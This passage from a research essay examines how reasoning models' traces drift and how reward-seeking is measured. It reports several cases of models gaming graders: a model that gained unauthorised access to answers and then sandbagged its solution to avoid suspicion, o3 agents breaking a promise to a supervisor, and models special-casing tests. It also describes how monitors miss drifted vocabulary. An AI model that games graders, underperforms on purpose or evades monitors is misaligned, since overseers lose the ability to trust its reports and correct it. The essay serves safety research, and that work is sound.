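| Language identification | A move to another language | Odd usage within one language |
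| Format validity | Missing or broken tags | A well-formed call with useless content |
| Model judge of legibility | Gibberish and confusing passages | Clear text that leaves out what the model did |

Most of these signals are ambiguous even when they change. Reasoning gets shorter when an agent drops padding, but also when it stops reasoning. KL divergence also rises in healthy runs, because any learning changes the policy. The mutual-information estimate that Wang and colleagues use detects generic reasoning, which the other signals can miss.

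Few studies report how often such signals raise false alarms or miss a change, but sampling error alone can hide a change in how often a rare word appears. Suppose a word appears in one response per 1,000 and an update doubles its frequency. A developer would have to compare about 23,500 responses from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. A popular chatbot produces that many quickly, but METR's sample of 81 traces would probably not contain the word at all. Testing 50,000 words at the same significance level could produce up to about 2,500 false alarms, so a search that broad needs a stricter threshold and even more text.

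### Judges of legibility and coverage

A language model can grade far more traces than people can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for this grading. The model scores each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether the user could follow the reasoning unaided, and on coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

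One of their examples is a question in English about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete explanation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace that only mentions computing the square root of 25 scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage because it skips the steps that lead to 25.

Emmons and colleagues tested the judge by damaging good traces. They encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense, changed language every few words or imitated the odd style of earlier models. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100 percent of the maximum to between 0 and 50 percent. When they instead removed steps, coverage scores fell, often without any change in legibility. The judge can detect heavy damage, but these checks do not establish how often it misses one odd noun in a long trace, or how well it agrees with human readers on natural text.

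They then scored several models on difficult questions, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and then with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model | Legibility, Pro as judge | Legibility, Flash as judge | Coverage, Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

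Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences between models negligible, but high averages can obscure how many traces fell short of full marks. A trace that loses one of four points scores 75 percent, so Qwen3's average of 97.3 percent could mean that about 11 percent of its traces lost a point. With the other judge, that share could be as high as 26 percent. A developer who changes judges during a project could mistake that difference for drift.

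The scores cover only traces that led to correct answers. This keeps muddled reasoning on questions a model cannot solve from affecting the result, but it may also exclude the least readable text, since R1's unreadable traces tended to accompany wrong answers. This filter and a different host may help explain why R1 scores 99 percent here, although Jose often found its reasoning nonsensical.

Emmons and colleagues adopted the strict language rule because an unexpected switch of language is worth flagging, but the rule gives clear English reasoning about a Ukrainian problem the same zero as random characters. The score therefore needs to be paired with a language detector to tell the two apart.

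Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train on these scores, since a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming easier to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explores training for monitorability, using one model to judge traces during reinforcement learning and three others to test the result. Its scores are variants of a measure that multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Separate test monitors make it harder for a model to succeed by learning one judge's quirks, although one of the three belongs to the same Qwen family as the training judge.

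### Whether the answer depends on the wording

A readable trace may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, test for this by changing the trace and measuring how probable the model's original answer remains. They remove the trace, paraphrase it or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated task. The expected results differ by type of reasoning:

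| Type of reasoning | Trace removed | Trace paraphrased | Irrelevant trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Answer less likely | Little change | Answer less likely |
| Encoded in a private scheme | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Answer less likely |
| Done inside the network while writing filler | Answer less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Written to justify an answer already chosen | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

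They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to show each of the last three patterns on three kinds of puzzle. Before this training, a comparable model solved 15 to 18 percent of the puzzles without reasoning and more than 90 percent with it, so solving them normally required a reasoning trace. Each test generally detected the pattern it was designed for, but the paraphrasing signal weakened later in training.

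The scoring formula complicates the results. If the answer has probability p with the original trace and q with the paraphrase, the paraphrasing score is

(log q − log p) / −(log q + log p)

A score of zero means the paraphrase made no difference, and values near −1 suggest a private scheme. But the same one-point drop in accuracy gives −0.05 when accuracy falls from 90 to 89 percent and −0.83 when it falls from 99.9 to 98.9 percent. Reinforcement learning often makes models more confident, as Jin and colleagues found, so the score could get much worse during training even if the model relies on exact wording no more than before. Comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues do, does not fix this. Developers should also report the plain change in accuracy.

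For odd vocabulary, the test can replace only the odd word. If replacing "illusions" with a plain phrase leaves accuracy unchanged, the word probably carried no hidden information. A fall in accuracy would not prove that it did, because the paraphraser may have misunderstood the word or the unfamiliar edit may have disrupted the model. Replacing equally common ordinary words in other traces would show how much editing alone lowers accuracy.

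### Why neither odd nor plain text settles intent

Odd text can come from chance, imitation, faulty software or an unnoticed preference in the grader, none of which requires the model to know that a grader exists. To call gaming deliberate, a researcher needs evidence that the model takes the grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A programming agent that always marks difficult tests to be skipped because this has worked before is gaming, but it is not reward-seeking if it has no concept of the grader.

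Gaming can also come with clear prose. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That reasoning exposed the gaming, but a model may also leave such thoughts out. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Grader awareness is not itself gaming, but because it can go unwritten, a trace that shows no sign of gaming is only weak evidence that none occurred.

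An undeserved reward does not prove gaming either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that many apparent exploits were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that inadequate tests had missed.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers can test for reward-seeking by telling a model what the grader prefers and checking whether it complies. In one such test, a late checkpoint of o3 saw a request for an odd number beside data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4. However, capable models often recognize such statements as tests. Some chose the user's preference because they thought the real graders would reward that choice, which makes a reward-seeking model look loyal to the user.

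Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore put the belief into the model's weights. Their method, Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning, begins with two mutually exclusive coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, that do not affect whether the program works. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other.

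A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and training manuals. The documents describe the preference but never show an AI model complying with it, because the trained model might imitate such examples. The researchers then fine-tune two copies of the same model, each on about 20 million tokens. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes, and in the second copy's documents these preferences are swapped.

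Finally, both copies do the same programming tasks, which do not mention the preferences. If the first copy uses single quotes in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would produce a negative gap, and one that ignores both would produce a gap near zero.

The second authority is necessary because a model that learns one party's preference may infer that others share it. In early experiments with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. When the grader and users directly conflict, the model cannot explain its choice by assuming that they agree.

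### What the tests found

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, before safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions of each conflict. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoint. For each pairing that included the grader, they calculated a probability of practically 100 percent that the gap had grown.

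Changes were much smaller in pairings without the grader, but the corresponding probabilities still ranged from 62 to 98 percent. The growth also varied by task. On coding problems with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users was more likely to have shrunk than grown.

A further experiment replaced code style with honesty. An agent needed a restricted file-editing tool to finish its task, but had to promise a supervisor never to use it in order to get the necessary rights. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other's reversed the two. The agents broke the promise at these rates, with about 300 attempts per condition:

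| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents. Documents that led it to believe the grader valued honesty made it honest, while those that led it to believe the opposite changed little. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they made promise-keeping more prominent. The results are still worrying because the late checkpoint's honesty depended so heavily on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. A similar pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

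The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to game programming tests. When the models chose between two ways of building lists in Python, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to game tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 points for the trained one. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so training on particular exploits appears to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

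To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, and its results did shift towards users compared with the original model's. A positive gap for the grader therefore does not prove that a model received no training to serve users.

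### Objections and replies

Later checkpoints might respond more strongly because they remember the documents better. Among the longest traces on ten of the task sets, the early checkpoint mentioned an implanted preference about 1 percent of the time and the late one about 11 percent. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only traces in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew, which weakens this explanation. But the filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's samples on each of those ten sets, leaving several comparisons without data, so the explanation can't be ruled out.

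Another concern is that a grader with a preference for quotation marks sounds more plausible than company leaders with one. In a comment on the forum post for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader suggested that this might have put the leadership at a disadvantage. The researchers had early and late checkpoints rate the documents for realism. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all authorities and showed no sign of favouring the grader's documents. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect how deeply it absorbs a document. Testing the grader against Python's official style guide would be a better check, but they have not run it.

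Fine-tuning may also change more than beliefs. Some copies produced garbled text and failed to stop, so the researchers excluded those outputs, though including them barely changed the trend. A clearer example is the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to game tasks by editing test files. After training on the documents, it edited test files only 2 percent of the time, no more than the ordinary model. It still passed an impossible test more often than the ordinary model, 39 percent of the time against 16 percent, by writing special cases into its program. Højmark and colleagues argue that the gaming survived. That is fair, but the document training may have changed its form, so the copies are imperfect substitutes for the original.

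Someone in the same forum discussion asked whether the method works only because no one has yet trained models to distrust such documents. One of the researchers agreed that it might fail with more capable models and that even current ones could probably learn to recognize false facts. A model that doubts the documents could produce a small gap even if it were strongly reward-seeking, so for now a large gap is more informative than a small one.

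Even a reliable gap does not show where an existing habit came from. A model that changes its quotation marks after learning which style the grader rewards is adapting to the grader, but its original style may have come from ordinary code on the internet.

### Five questions for an unexplained habit

The following sequence combines the methods described so far, ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. It is not a published protocol, and no study has validated it as a whole.

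If the behavior disappears when the same weights, prompts and sampling settings are run in different serving software, the original software is the likely cause.

**Does the feature raise the grader's score in matched outputs?** If the score consistently rises when only the feature changes, the grader favors that feature, whether or not the model has learned this.

**Does removing it cost accuracy?** A loss greater than that from comparable edits suggests that the feature helps the model work.

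If training runs with different random seeds develop the same behavior, chance is an unlikely cause. Finding the real cause may take a further run with a different starting model or grader.

To test whether a habit depends on the model's beliefs about the grader, researchers can teach two copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader and the user, as in the o3 experiments. A large difference in the habit between the copies suggests that the model can use it to please the grader. If outputs with the habit also score higher than matched outputs without it, deliberate gaming would be a serious possibility.

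For goblin vocabulary and the broken tool tags that Hao and colleagues observed, the published answers are incomplete:

| Question | Goblin vocabulary | Broken tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| Survives other serving software? | Not reported, but mentions rose during training | Not reported, but the fault developed during training |
| Raises the grader's score? | Probably, though the audit did not isolate the effect of the words | No for empty calls, unknown for the first stray tags |
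| Costs accuracy to remove? | Not reported | Not tested directly, though another tool format restored simple calls |
| Appears in separate runs? | In successive models, which were not independent | In two small models with different training histories |
| Changes with beliefs about the grader? | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5.5 cannot count as a separate run, because its fine-tuning data already contained mentions of goblins. However, OpenAI published a command that starts its coding agent without the instruction against mentioning them. An outsider could use it to compare success on the same programming tasks with and without that instruction, which would partly answer the third question.

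A belief test for goblins would train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader enjoys creature metaphors and users dislike them, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Both sets of documents would mention goblins equally often, so a general increase in the word's use would cancel out when the copies are compared. If the two copies used the word equally often, there would be little reason to suspect that the model was trying to please anyone.

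Tool-tag breakdown needs fewer tests because its final state, an empty call, earns no reward and so cannot be successful gaming. But the stray tags that appeared earlier may have accompanied rewarded outputs, and a developer would need the saved rollouts to find out.

### How drift can become useful for gaming

A habit can change from drift to gaming during training. A phrase may first spread by chance, while it has no effect on the score. If the developer later adds a judge that gives extra reward for each use of the phrase, the model may learn to write it even where it is false, such as "I have checked every case" when it has checked none. The model is then gaming the judge, even though the text never changed suddenly.

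Monitoring can create the same pressure. Suppose 10 percent of gaming rollouts describe the exploit in drifted vocabulary and the rest describe it plainly. A monitor catches 90 percent of the plain descriptions but only 30 percent of the drifted ones, and every rollout it catches loses its reward. Of 100 gaming rollouts, 9 plain ones and 7 drifted ones still earn reward. Drifted vocabulary now appears in 44 percent of the rewarded gaming rollouts, even though none of it was a deliberate attempt to evade the monitor.

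Keeping the monitor out of the reward may not avoid this pressure entirely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that using traces to find and repair exploitable tasks could exert a similar pressure across successive training runs, because the exploits that remain are those the traces did not reveal. Deliberate concealment would go further, with the model using the drifted words more often when it believed a monitor was reading.

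The evidence for this whole progression is still indirect. The o3 experiments show that choices as trivial as quotation marks depended more on beliefs about the grader as training continued, but the experiments did not track a habit that had arisen by itself. There is also little sign that o3 used its odd vocabulary to conceal anything. In tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that early and late checkpoints openly reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts.
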